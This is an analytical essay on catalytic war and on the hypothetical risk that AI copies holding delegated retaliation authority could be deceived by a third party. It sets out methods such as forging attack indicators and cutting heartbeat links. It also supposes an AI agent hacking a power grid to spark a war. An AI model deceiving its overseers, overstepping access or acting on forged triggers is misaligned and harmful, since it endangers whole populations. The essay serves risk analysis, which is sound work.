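# Catalytic conflict: how a third party could set off AI systems that retaliate on their own

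## Retaliation by AI copies that have lost contact

An isolated AI retaliator is a hypothetical copy of an AI system that its owner has authorized to strike back at a rival, and that can no longer reach the owner or the other copies. The reasons for considering it come mostly from nuclear strategy, because governments with nuclear weapons have had to decide who may retaliate once their leaders are dead or out of reach. The question is whether an outsider could deliberately trigger such a copy to start a catalytic war, a war between two rivals that a third party provokes for its own ends.

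### Why a state would delegate retaliation

A state deters a nuclear attack by making the attacker expect one in return. The attacker will not expect one if its first strike can destroy the defender's means of retaliating. The retired US admiral Winnefeld (2019) therefore argues that deterrence is stable only if no country can carry out such a strike successfully. The defender needs a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that survive the first strike and someone who can still order their use.

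The people who can order an arsenal's use are usually easier to eliminate than the weapons. A large arsenal may be spread across hundreds of silos, aircraft and submarines, while the authority to fire it may rest with one leader and a few deputies who depend on a limited number of communication links. An attack that kills those leaders or cuts them off is called a decapitation, and it can leave an intact arsenal that nobody is authorized to use.

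One answer is to decide very fast. Winnefeld writes that the United States built the ability to respond while an attack is still under way, before it loses most of its forces, its command system and possibly the president. That leaves little time to verify the attack. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Allies also offer some insurance. In *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, Hoell (2026) describes how British and French forces complicate an attacker's plans, since either could retaliate after the attacker had destroyed another ally's arsenal.

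With delegation, the leader decides in advance when somebody else may act and writes it down. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare this with a US president's alternatives. Constitutional succession runs from the vice president through congressional leaders to the cabinet, and few of those people would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Passing command down the military hierarchy could leave several people acting as president at once if links to some officials came back and then failed again. Advance instructions avoid both problems and cost almost nothing. They also remove much of the reason to attack the leadership, because the orders have already gone out.

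Delegating launch authority runs into what Feaver named the always-never dilemma. As War on the Rocks summarises it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never when no such order exists. Delegation makes it more likely that a legitimate order will be carried out, but it also raises the risk of an unauthorised launch. A commander who must act after every link has failed cannot wait for headquarters to send an unlocking code, so he has to hold everything a launch requires. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must also be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they hand authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis.

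A delegate that loses contact stands down in a fail-safe arrangement and moves towards retaliation in a fail-deadly one. The designers of the Soviet Perimeter system intended it to be fail-deadly. Only a fail-deadly arrangement defeats a decapitation strike, but it also gives an outsider a reason to interfere with communications.

### What Eisenhower's commanders had to judge

In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower began approving advance authorisations for commanders to use nuclear weapons, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). The first covered air defence over US territory, and broader ones followed for cases in which commanders had no time or no means to consult higher authority. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower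 and Ford administrations.

The order to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, applied only if a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", as authenticated through procedures that the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff was impossible. Censors removed the next part from the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, gives the substance: if Soviet strategic forces had attacked the country and nobody could reach the president, the commander had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory. If the attack was on US troops overseas, commanders there could strike the attacking forces, but not automatically the Soviet Union itself. In both cases, commanders first had to "make every effort" to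 consult the president, so far as this was consistent with preserving their command. Burr adds that the authority lapsed as soon as they could talk to the president or a successor again.

That left one commander to judge whether the reports of attack were true, whether the attack was big enough to count, whether silence from Washington meant a dead president or a broken line, and how long he could keep trying to make contact before he lost his own forces. Eisenhower's drafters confined the instructions to major assaults so that a border skirmish would not qualify. Eisenhower himself tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and asked Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defence, to brief the commanders so that they would all understand the text the same way.

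Their own inclinations were a further risk. General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would hit Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing. That would have been a pre-emptive attack rather than retaliation.

The identity of the attacker got less attention than it would now. Feaver and Geers remark that ballistic missiles can be traced to where they were launched, and Eisenhower's instructions referred to "Sino-Soviet forces" as if they were one opponent. As late as October 1968, a plan provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. An attack by one country could therefore have led to the destruction of the other. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to add the option of responding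 against only one of them.

It is not publicly known whether any of this survives. Feaver and Geers cite a reported 1976 plan to revoke at least some of the authorisations, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements remained (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### The letters of last resort

Britain gives the delegate more time and usually less to decide. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. McKeon (2024), in *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*, reports that the letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. Citing the historian Peter Hennessy, he lists four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, put the submarine under an ally's command, or leave the decision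 to the captain. The list is not official. In *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, tompashby reports that when a journalist asked the Ministry of Defence about it in July 2026, the ministry said it held no information on the options.

Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who later worked on nuclear policy at the ministry, argues in *United Kingdom* that the letters deter whatever they contain, because an adversary cannot rule out that the prime minister ordered retaliation. The system has no permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone supplies the code, because the captain may have to act with no government left. The submarine sails with all the information it needs for a launch. In peacetime its missiles are untargeted and at several days' notice to fire.

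The captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks. Hennessy described the last one in The Independent. After a secret number of days, the captain tunes in to the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4, and its absence counts as a sign that the United Kingdom no longer exists. The captain can gather evidence this way but cannot ask London what has happened, because a submarine on patrol does not transmit, to avoid giving away its position. Gower writes that it would break silence only if it could no longer do its deterrent job.

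Eisenhower's commanders had to determine the facts and, within limits, choose the response, while a British captain whose letter contains a plain order only has to determine the facts. In both cases, the leader cannot settle the facts in advance, and a third party can mislead whoever has to determine them. A third party that can make the captain open the letter does not need to know what it contains.

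Written orders also go out of date. McKeon relates that Tony Blair was troubled to learn that a submarine had sailed just before he took office, carrying John Major's letter for nearly three months. A delegate out of contact may be following the wishes of a leader who has been replaced.

### The same arrangement with AI copies

If an AI system took the captain's place, the situation would have much the same parts. The following example uses a letter for each party and invented numbers. No government is known to have such a scheme.

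| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The party for which the copies retaliate | State A |
| Rival | The party they would strike | State B |
| Third party | The party that tries to set the two against each other | State C |
| Copy | One running instance of the AI system, with delegated authority | Five copies of one model, at five sites |
| Trigger | The condition under which a copy may act | Signs that B has attacked A, together with 24 hours of silence from A |
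| Means of retaliation | What a copy can do to the rival | Cyberattacks on B's power grid and payment systems |

A sends every copy an hourly heartbeat, a message confirming only that A still exists and is in control. Each copy also receives indicators, which are single pieces of evidence about an attack, such as a radar track, a seismic reading or a report from another copy. In quiet times the five copies can compare what they receive. A has still authorised each one to act alone, because if three of the five had to agree, an attack that destroyed the links between them would prevent any retaliation. Once a copy can reach neither A nor the other four, it is isolated and has only its local indicators, its stored instructions and a clock.

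The copy could also retaliate with nuclear weapons or by economic means, such as seizing B's assets or automatically halting trade. These responses would differ greatly in damage, speed and the chance of undoing a mistake, but the copy would face the same problem of evidence.

Copies presumably appeal to A because they are cheaper to multiply than submarines, they can react faster than any crew, and an attacker would have to find all five, though this is an inference. In 2017, Feaver and Geers wrote that cyberattacks might move too quickly even for a commander with delegated powers, so the nearest equivalent of nuclear delegation would be automated authority. They expected this authority to stay defensive, because a counterattack would take a lot of human planning and the defender would often not know whom to hit. The need for human planning becomes a weaker objection as AI systems take over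 such work, but the difficulty of identifying the attacker remains, and C would exploit it in the example.

### What governments have committed themselves to

SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found in June 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its evidence includes a 2022 joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and China's official account of the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. According to AI Frontiers, the two presidents agreed there that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers also cites Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions.

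These are commitments about nuclear weapons. A copy that could black out B's cities by cyberattack would fall outside them.

The commentary says confidently that no AI system has the power to decide on nuclear use. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. SIPRI mentions Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, but steering itself is different from deciding whether to retaliate. No AI system is publicly known to have authority over strategic retaliation, nuclear or otherwise. Such authority could be secret, however, as Eisenhower's authorisations were until the early 1980s.

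AI Frontiers goes further and predicts that no government will ever delegate a launch to a machine, chiefly because leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives. But Eisenhower reluctantly delegated that decision, under certain conditions, to a handful of generals he trusted, fearing that an attack might leave nobody to make it. His example shows that fear of decapitation can outweigh the wish to keep control, though it is far from showing that a leader would trust software. The political barrier to delegating cyber retaliation is presumably lower.

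### Two routes to a false trigger

Suppose A is unharmed, B has done nothing, and C wants a copy to strike B. The trigger has two parts, and C can try to influence either.

C can forge the evidence. It might use spoofing, sending false signals that pass for genuine ones, so that a copy's indicators show an attack that never happened. Or it might use a false flag, actually attacking A but making B appear responsible.

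C can also cut a copy's contact with its owner. If the heartbeats stop arriving, the copy can't tell whether its owner is alive or dead. If A had made silence alone the trigger, cutting contact would be enough to make the copy retaliate.

A's copies retaliate only if they have lost contact with A and also detect signs of attack. The second condition guards against ordinary breakdowns, because a storm that takes out a cable does not also produce a radar track. It protects less than it appears to against deliberate deception by C. A real decapitation strike would silence A and produce signs of attack at the same moment, so a copy that has just lost contact has some reason to give more weight to the next alarm. If C cuts the line first, a less convincing forgery can therefore work.

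## What catalytic war is and whether it was ever plausible

A war is catalytic if a third party wants it and acts to bring it about, and the two rivals fight each other rather than the third party. If the rivals don't fight, it was only an attempt. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the political scientist James Johnson explains that the name comes from chemistry because the third party, like a catalyst, was supposed to come through unscathed. The third party hopes for this, but the definition doesn't require it, so a government that sets its neighbours at war and then loses its own cities to the fallout has still started a catalytic war.

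### Kahn's list of dangers

In *Some Problems in the Near Future* (1962), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn listed ten dangers of many countries having nuclear weapons, ending with "catalytic and anonymous war". He thought many countries would be able to worsen a crisis between two other powers, or start a war between them, for their own purposes, and that some would feel pressure to do it.

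Kahn's version depends on anonymity. He imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles from submarines like the American Polaris boats. Several countries might own such submarines, and the victim presumably could not tell whose had fired. If there were an obvious suspect, a third country could attack with less fear of discovery. Kahn added that suitcase bombs would let private groups try the same thing. Feaver and Geers remark that investigators can trace a ballistic missile to its launch point, but that does little to identify the attacker when the launch point is in the open ocean, which no country owns.

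Kahn offered these as possibilities and did not estimate how likely they were. He asked how the country that had lost two cities should react, but did not explain why it would strike back before finding out who was responsible, so sceptics can begin by questioning whether it would.

His fear also depended on nuclear weapons spreading widely, which others expected to happen quickly. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that a dozen or more states could have them within perhaps six years. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist formerly at the RAND Corporation, reviewed such forecasts in a 1976 essay reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). In the 22 years after Britain's first test, only three more countries had tested a nuclear explosive, so the many possible culprits in Kahn's example had not appeared. Wohlstetter still thought further spread was dangerous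 because it would disperse the means of reckless attack along with the means of deterrence, and even a distant small power could reach the United States by putting short-range missiles on freighters.

### Conflicts that resemble it

Several other kinds of conflict share some features with catalytic war.

| Kind of conflict | Who sets it off | What they intend | Who fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic war | A third party | War between two rivals | The two rivals |
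| Accidental war | Nobody on purpose; the cause is a fault, a mistake or an unauthorised act | No war | The two rivals |
| Inadvertent escalation | One of the rivals, through a deliberate but limited act | A smaller conflict than the one that follows | The two rivals |
| Proxy war | An outside power that arms or pays a local force | To hurt a rival without fighting it directly | The local force, against the rival or the rival's own client |
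| Bait and bleed | A third party | A long war that exhausts both rivals | The two rivals |
| Staged provocation | One of the two countries, usually the stronger | An excuse to attack the other | The same two countries |
| Catalytic posture | A threatened state with nuclear weapons of its own | Help from a powerful patron | Nobody, if the patron settles the crisis |

A catalytic war would look like an accident to the rivals, since neither had planned it. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, accordingly writes of the risk of catalysing an accidental confrontation. Preventing a deliberately provoked war is different from preventing an accident, however. Engineers can reduce the rate of ordinary faults, but a third party that wants a war can study the improved system, look for a remaining weakness and choose when to exploit it. A good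 safety record is therefore only weak evidence that a system would withstand a deliberate attempt to set it off.

The same events can be inadvertent escalation or catalytic war, depending on whether a third party arranged them. Paul Bracken of Yale worried that someone might hastily and wrongly conclude that an attack at sea was part of a larger plan, according to a New York Review of Books review of *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, the report of a Harvard project on avoiding nuclear war. If a third party had carried out the attack to produce that conclusion, the war that followed would be catalytic.

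"Bait and bleed" is the political scientist John Mearsheimer's term for provoking two rivals into a long war and staying out while they wear each other down. It meets all three conditions, so it is best treated as catalytic war with a particular purpose. Other purposes need much less fighting. A third party that only wants to wreck a peace negotiation, for example, might be satisfied with one exchange of attacks.

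Kahn treated staged provocation as a separate danger and called it the agent-provocateur problem. A large country that wants to attack a small one usually needs an excuse. Once small countries have nuclear weapons, the large one can arrange or fake a missile launch by its intended victim and then disarm that country by force, perhaps with wide approval. The deception could be the same as in a catalytic war, but the deceiver is one of the two countries that fight. In the example of states A, B and C, a faction of generals inside A could forge signs of an attack by B to set off A's copies. That would not be a catalytic war, because no third party started it, but an isolated copy would receive the same evidence in either case.

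Vipin Narang's "catalytic posture" is the easiest idea to confuse with catalytic war because they share a word. His 2014 book on the nuclear strategies of regional powers distinguishes states that plan to retaliate after being hit, states that plan to use nuclear weapons early against a stronger conventional army, and states with a catalytic posture, which use their weapons mainly to make a powerful patron step in and rescue them when they are already in danger. Michael Krepon's review of the book, *Nuclear Postures* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), names South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as states that began with a catalytic posture.

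How far such a state can count on its patron is uncertain. In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), Andrew Coe discusses how Narang measures this. Coe notes that the United States intervened effectively to protect Pakistan in every crisis between 1986 and 1991. But Narang also counts South Africa as having a reliable patron, while conceding that the chance of American help may have been only slightly above zero. Coe argues that China, France and India had reliable patrons too by that standard.

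### Two hoaxes and an agent without orders

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still fighting in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the following week that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert for about a day. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted Mukherjee, who denied making the call. Dawn later reported that investigators had traced it to Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison.

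If that is right, and if Sheikh wanted India and Pakistan to fight, then one prisoner with a telephone attempted a catalytic war. If he only wanted to cause trouble, he lacked the intent that catalytic war requires, and the call was a dangerous prank. Either way, the call came during a real attack, when a threat from India was easy to believe. The deception failed because other people could reach the man the caller was impersonating.

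The 2016 case is weaker. A site called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. Johnson opens his Modern War Institute article with this incident, as a modern version of the catalytic danger. It shows that a fabricated story can draw a nuclear warning from a senior minister. But nothing in Johnson's account suggests that the people behind the site wanted a war, and a message on Twitter is much less serious than an order to the armed forces.

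An attack that an AI agent launches without orders is harder to classify. Suppose a company in C runs an agent that searches for weaknesses in software, and the agent breaks into A's power grid through computers in B. One of A's copies, already cut off, detects an attack from B and retaliates. If the agent was looking for data or a higher score on some test, the war is an accident, even if the break-in was deliberate. But if the agent broke in because it expected A and B to fight, and because the fighting would further a goal it was pursuing, then the agent is itself the third party and the war is catalytic, even though no human wanted it.

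A workable test is whether the agent would have done the same thing if it had expected no war to follow. Investigators would need records of the agent's reasoning to apply this test, and A's copy would not have them. The distinction affects who is to blame and how to prevent the next case, but not the evidence available to the copy.

### Wohlstetter, Rowen and the sceptical case

Johnson acknowledges that many people considered the Cold War idea of catalytic war unworkable. Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, who worked together at RAND in the 1950s, both cast doubt on parts of it, but neither made a general case against it.

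According to Henry Sokolski's account in Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter's 1961 essay on nuclear sharing in NATO was about what new nuclear forces do to alliances. Wohlstetter thought the trouble started with the new nuclear power itself, because an ally with its own bomb could reduce the alliance's cohesion and its ability to defend itself. Countries that already had nuclear weapons each tended to regard the next country to acquire them as the problem. In an address published in 1968, he considered whether a small force could protect its owner by "triggering one major power against the other". He doubted it, because small forces had technical defects that limited their potential for this. He gave the example of France, whose whole arsenal the Soviet Union could neutralise with only a small share of its own forces.

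Wohlstetter was assessing an ally that openly holds nuclear weapons and hopes to pull a protector into its own quarrel, which is close to Narang's catalytic posture. The weakness of such an ally's force has little bearing on a hidden third party that deceives both sides without firing anything.

Rowen wrote the chapter on catalytic war in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985). According to The New York Review of Books, he did not rate the likelihood highly, and he saw clear common interests between the two superpowers. He used the term broadly, to cover terrorist plots but also cases in which the superpowers are drawn into a third country's dispute because they back opposite sides. Under the three conditions, a local war that draws in both superpowers is catalytic only if somebody intended that result. Rowen's low estimate therefore covers more than deliberate provocation, and it concerns two governments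 with a great deal to lose.

A fuller sceptical case requires four claims: the rivals' leaders would suspect a trick, they could safely wait, both rivals would prefer peace, and the third party would risk its own ruin. The review attributes only the common interest in peace to Rowen. The other three claims are a reconstruction from general reasoning about deterrence.

This case is persuasive for the United States and the Soviet Union when tensions were low. Each had forces that would survive a first strike, each had reason to doubt that the other would begin a suicidal war with a single missile, and few third parties could have staged a larger attack. The case is less persuasive for a crisis, when either side might already have been expecting an attack. Johnson observes that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that such a war was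 implausible, because so few third parties had nuclear weapons.

### Johnson's revival

Johnson's main argument is that the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could instead interfere with the early-warning systems or news that leaders rely on, which may be easier than acquiring a bomb. If he is right, the defects of small arsenals that Wohlstetter described no longer protect anyone, since a forged message does not have to get past Soviet air defences.

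How easy it would be is less clear. In the Modern War Institute article, Johnson accepts that an attack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated non-state groups, and he expects AI to lower that barrier. This is a forecast. For the path from deception to nuclear war he relies on three fictional scenarios:

- A non-state group stages a cyber operation against two states and makes each believe that the other is responsible. One of them thinks an attack is imminent and strikes first.
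- During a period of tension, somebody floods social media with false satellite images and other data showing suspicious movements by one state's mobile missile launchers. The other state cannot establish whether the material is genuine, and its generals press it to act.
- A state hires hackers to make a video of another country's commanders plotting a surprise attack, and leaks it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of that country's rival.

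In all three of Johnson's scenarios, the deceived state attacks because it believes the other side is about to. A's copies, however, may act only on signs that B has already attacked, so C would have to fake an attack and not just the preparations for one. Preparations are easier to fake because they cause no damage and everyone expects them to be partly hidden. Johnson's scenarios therefore apply more directly to a state that might strike first than to a copy that may only retaliate. The difference is smaller for cyberattacks, because C could carry out a real one and plant evidence pointing to B.

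### Suspicion, delay and a common interest

A small attack is a strange way for a large nuclear power to begin a war, because it warns the victim without disarming it. The victim's leaders therefore have reason to ask who else might benefit. But Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about the other side and see what they expect to see, and that they are less likely to investigate carefully before deciding who was responsible.

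An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that on an ordinary day A puts the chances of a real attack by B and a forgery by C at 1 in 10,000 each, and that the two would look identical to A. When an alarm comes, the two explanations are equally likely. In a crisis, A might raise its estimate for a real attack to 1 in 100. If it leaves its estimate for a forgery unchanged, it will now judge a real attack to be 100 times as likely as a forgery when the same alarm comes. But a crisis is also when C would choose to act, so A ought to raise both estimates, and C can deceive leaders who raise only the first.

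An isolated copy could keep some of this suspicion. A can write the possibility of a third party into the copy's instructions, and the copy would not have the fatigue and stress that Johnson describes in human decision-makers. But it could not follow up a suspicion by asking someone, whereas Zardari's officials had other governments to help them check a voice on the telephone. It would have only its local indicators, which C may have tampered with.

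The sceptics' second protection is time, because a state whose forces can survive a first strike can usually delay its reply while it finds out more. Johnson objects that the time available has shrunk, especially where a state plans to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. Even in the 1980s, some people doubted that leaders would have time to decide. The same review in The New York Review of Books covers *The Button*, in which the journalist Daniel Ford quotes Henry Kissinger as saying that American strategy could work only if some field commander had discretion to retaliate "when he thinks a nuclear war has started". An isolated copy of an AI system would be in the same position as that commander.

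Johnson lists the circumstances in which manipulated information could be catastrophic during a crisis between nuclear powers: compromised communications, arsenals on high alert, very little time to decide, and launch authority delegated in advance, for instance to submarine commanders. By definition, an isolated copy has lost its communications and holds delegated authority. A sets its deadline. A well-hidden copy might be able to wait for weeks, longer than most human crews under attack. But waiting helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime, and while C keeps the links down, most of the evidence that could correct the copy's mistake cannot reach it.

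The common interest in peace, which Rowen emphasised, fails more completely. Governments act on it by talking to each other. Bracken wanted a continuous channel between American and Soviet authorities for this reason, and in Johnson's scenario about missile launchers, the state under suspicion might still avert war by reassuring the other through a back channel. Each side also has to know that the other wants peace. Stephen Meyer, who wrote about Soviet views in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, pointed out that those views were hard to read from outside because there were no memoirs, public hearings or talkative former officials.

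B cannot reassure a copy that has no working links. Even if a message from B arrived, the copy would have reason to distrust it, since B would send the same denial if it were guilty. A deeper problem is that A gave its copies authority to act once A no longer exists, when it has no peace left to protect. The threat deters B only if B believes the copies will retaliate even though nothing can then be saved. A copy that wrongly concludes that A is gone will also conclude that A and B no longer share an interest in peace. A could order its copies to stand down whenever they are in doubt, but it would have to do so in advance, and the order would weaken deterrence somewhat.

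### Making each rival blame the other

If C deceives only A, then B is innocent and calm, and can tell A so. To remove that protection, the third party in Johnson's "double-sided" attack strikes both states and persuades each that the other did it. B now mixes its denials with accusations, and when it puts its forces on alert because it believes it is under attack, A takes the alert as confirmation that B attacked. B misreads A's honest reactions in the same way.

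Attacking both sides has a weakness that Johnson does not discuss in the Modern War Institute article. If the two governments share what they know, they will find that both were attacked at about the same time and that both deny launching an attack. That is much less surprising if a third party attacked both than if either government is guilty. The method therefore works best against rivals who do not talk, or who talk only to threaten each other.

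C's ideal targets would be two isolated copies, one on each side. If B had copies of its own and C cut off one of them along with one of A's, neither copy could receive word that the other side had been attacked too. But deceiving A's isolated copy alone might be enough to produce the first strike, because B's denials could not reach it. B would then be responding to a real attack from A, and C would not need to forge anything more.

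### The danger to the third party

C runs a risk of its own whether or not the rivals' leaders can talk or wait. During the Cold War, a nuclear exchange between the superpowers could have harmed countries far from the fighting, and survivors who identified the culprit might have taken revenge, which could have destroyed a small state.

Kahn argued that a third party might take the risk because it could stay anonymous. Johnson adds that digital methods are cheap, and that some potential users have an apocalyptic outlook and would not be deterred by the consequences. A group without territory also gives the victims less to retaliate against. These points matter most for terrorists and sects, and do little to show that an ordinary government would take the risk.

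The means of retaliation change the calculation more. If A's copy blacks out B's cities by cyberattack, no fallout drifts over C. And because the copy cannot question anyone before it acts, C's disguise has to hold only until the strike. But A is unharmed in this example. Once its links are restored, A can call off the other copies, tell B what happened and help B look for whoever cut the links. C would then face two wronged states with a shared reason to find it, so the plan would make sense only if C expected to gain a lot from even a short war between them.

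## When a third party gains from starting a war

Before trying to deceive A's copy, C would weigh what it could gain from a war against the danger of exposure. As a simple illustration, the attempt pays when

s × G > c + d × L

Here s is the chance that the deception works and the copy strikes B, G is C's net gain from the war that follows, c is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance that somebody identifies C, and L is what C loses if identified.

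Suppose that G = 100, c = 5 and L = 400, so that C would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from the war. At d = 0.2 the right-hand side is 85, and the attempt is worthwhile only if s exceeds 0.85. At d = 0.05 it is 25, and s need only exceed 0.25. Once d passes about 0.24, even a deception that is certain to work is not worth trying. These numbers are invented, but they show how much identification matters when L is large. Each extra percentage point of d raises the required s by four points, while doubling c raises it by only five. If a group has nothing to lose from exposure, L is zero and the attempt is worthwhile as soon as s exceeds 0.05.

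G can be large even if the rivals stop short of war. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, gives an example from 2001. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had sent troops to the Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. In December, militants whom the paper describes as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised, and Musharraf moved his troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. If the militants wanted relief from pressure, the mobilisation gave them some without a war.

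The formula leaves out several factors. It uses the same d whether or not the deception works, although a failed attempt probably leaves more people able to investigate. It also leaves out timing, since even a quick and correct identification of C may come too late to stop an isolated copy. And C acts on its own estimates of s and d, so an overconfident C may try when it shouldn't.

### Deterring B can tempt C

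A decides how readily its copies retaliate. Let r be the chance that a copy retaliates after a real attack by B. B will hold back if r times the damage it would suffer exceeds its gain from attacking, so A wants r to be high. A can raise r most easily by accepting weaker evidence or shortening the wait, but both also make a forgery more likely to succeed. Making retaliation more automatic therefore deters B better but also raises s for everyone else. The table gives three invented settings.

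| How readily a copy retaliates | Chance that it answers a real attack (r) | Chance that a forgery works (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Moderately | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Almost automatically | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Suppose B would gain 100 by destroying A's leadership and lose 200 if a copy retaliated. B holds back whenever r exceeds 0.5, so the cautious setting is enough to deter B. It also keeps C out, even at d = 0.05, because C needs s to exceed 0.25. A more automatic setting would expose A to provocation without adding deterrence.

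Now suppose the copies could do only 125 in damage. B then holds back only if r exceeds 0.8, so A must choose the almost automatic setting. C will then try if d = 0.05, but not if d = 0.2, because it would need s to exceed 0.85. An owner that can retaliate only weakly therefore has the strongest reason to make its copies automatic, and depends most on someone being able to identify C afterwards.

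A could instead give the copies more destructive means. If they could do 250 of damage, the cautious setting would deter B again. But a more damaging war may also be worth more to C. If G doubles to 200, then at d = 0.05 C gains from trying to start a war whenever s exceeds 0.125, and s is 0.15 even under the cautious setting. Evidence that separates real attacks from forged ones more reliably is the only clear improvement, because it can lower s without lowering r.

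C may also be able to study the copies beforehand. A has to tell B something about them, because they can't deter B if B doesn't know they exist. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) analyses a game in which a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even though it can't always tell who attacked. That game has only one attacker, whereas here C would hear the same signals as B and could learn from them what the copies respond to.

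Such knowledge is useful to C even if it leaves the average s unchanged. Suppose a forgery works 80% of the time in some conditions and never in others, and the two are equally common. At d = 0.1, C needs s to exceed 0.45, so it stays out if it can't tell the conditions apart, because s then averages only 0.4. Knowing which conditions are favourable lets C wait for them and then try. A human commander's judgement is hard to rehearse against, but a stolen copy of the software might let C find out in advance how the real system would respond.

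### Fear of being struck first

*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), a full article on the subject, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in the same year as Kahn's list. Three other models cover parts of the problem, but none includes a third party that simply wants both rivals to fight.

The oldest account is the economist Thomas Schelling's, from 1960, of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two players each choose whether to wait or attack. Both prefer peace, but each would rather strike first than be struck. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) reports that Schelling supposed each side feared an irrational attack by the other, and worked out what the two would do as this fear grew.

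The Stag Hunt, which appears elsewhere in O'Neill's survey, is a game with the same structure. A player ranks mutual peace highest at 4, attacking a player who waits at 3, mutual attack at 2, and waiting while the other attacks at 1. For illustration, these ranks can be treated as amounts. If the other side attacks irrationally with probability p and otherwise waits, then waiting is worth 4 − 3p on average and attacking is worth 3 − p. Waiting is better as long as p is below one half. Above that, both players attack even though both prefer peace.

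If a crisis has already brought p to 0.45, a third party only has to raise it slightly, and doesn't have to make an attack look certain. O'Neill also describes a model by Barry Nalebuff in which each government's fear of a strike depends on how much it thinks the other fears one. In that model, an outside event raises both fears together, and C could cause that event.

The result depends on an advantage to striking first. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, make the same point about pre-emptive war generally. In their version, a few leaders would attack no matter what. Fear of them leads those who would lose little by fighting to attack too, and fear of both groups leads those who would lose slightly more to do the same. Under some assumptions, everybody ends up attacking. Talking or making gestures of goodwill that require some sacrifice can help, but in general only a binding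 peace treaty removes the problem.

Replacing A's leader with an isolated copy removes A's half of this mechanism, because the copy may only retaliate and so nobody can frighten it into striking first. But B's half gets worse. To B, a copy that might respond to a forgery is the opponent who attacks for no good reason, and B cannot lower p by reassuring it.

Whether B would then strike first depends on whether it could find the copies. If they would survive and retaliate, as A intends, B has little to gain by striking first, and most of Schelling's result no longer holds. If B knows where they are, it has a reason to destroy them before someone sets them off. C might then cause a war by persuading B that a copy was about to be triggered, without having to deceive any of the copies.

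### Provocation by message

The model in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) has a third player. The leaders of two countries each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and neither knows how averse the other is to being hawkish. Before they choose, an extremist with influence in one of the countries sends a public message. He knows how averse his home leader is to being hawkish, and he wants that leader to be hawkish and the foreign leader to be dovish.

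Let k be a leader's own cost of being hawkish, m the gain from being the only hawk, h the harm from being the only dove, and p the chance that the other leader is hawkish. Being hawkish is then better than being dovish by

m − k + (h − m) × p

When h is larger than m, a leader becomes more inclined to be hawkish the more he fears that the other leader will be. This is the case in which a provocation can work.

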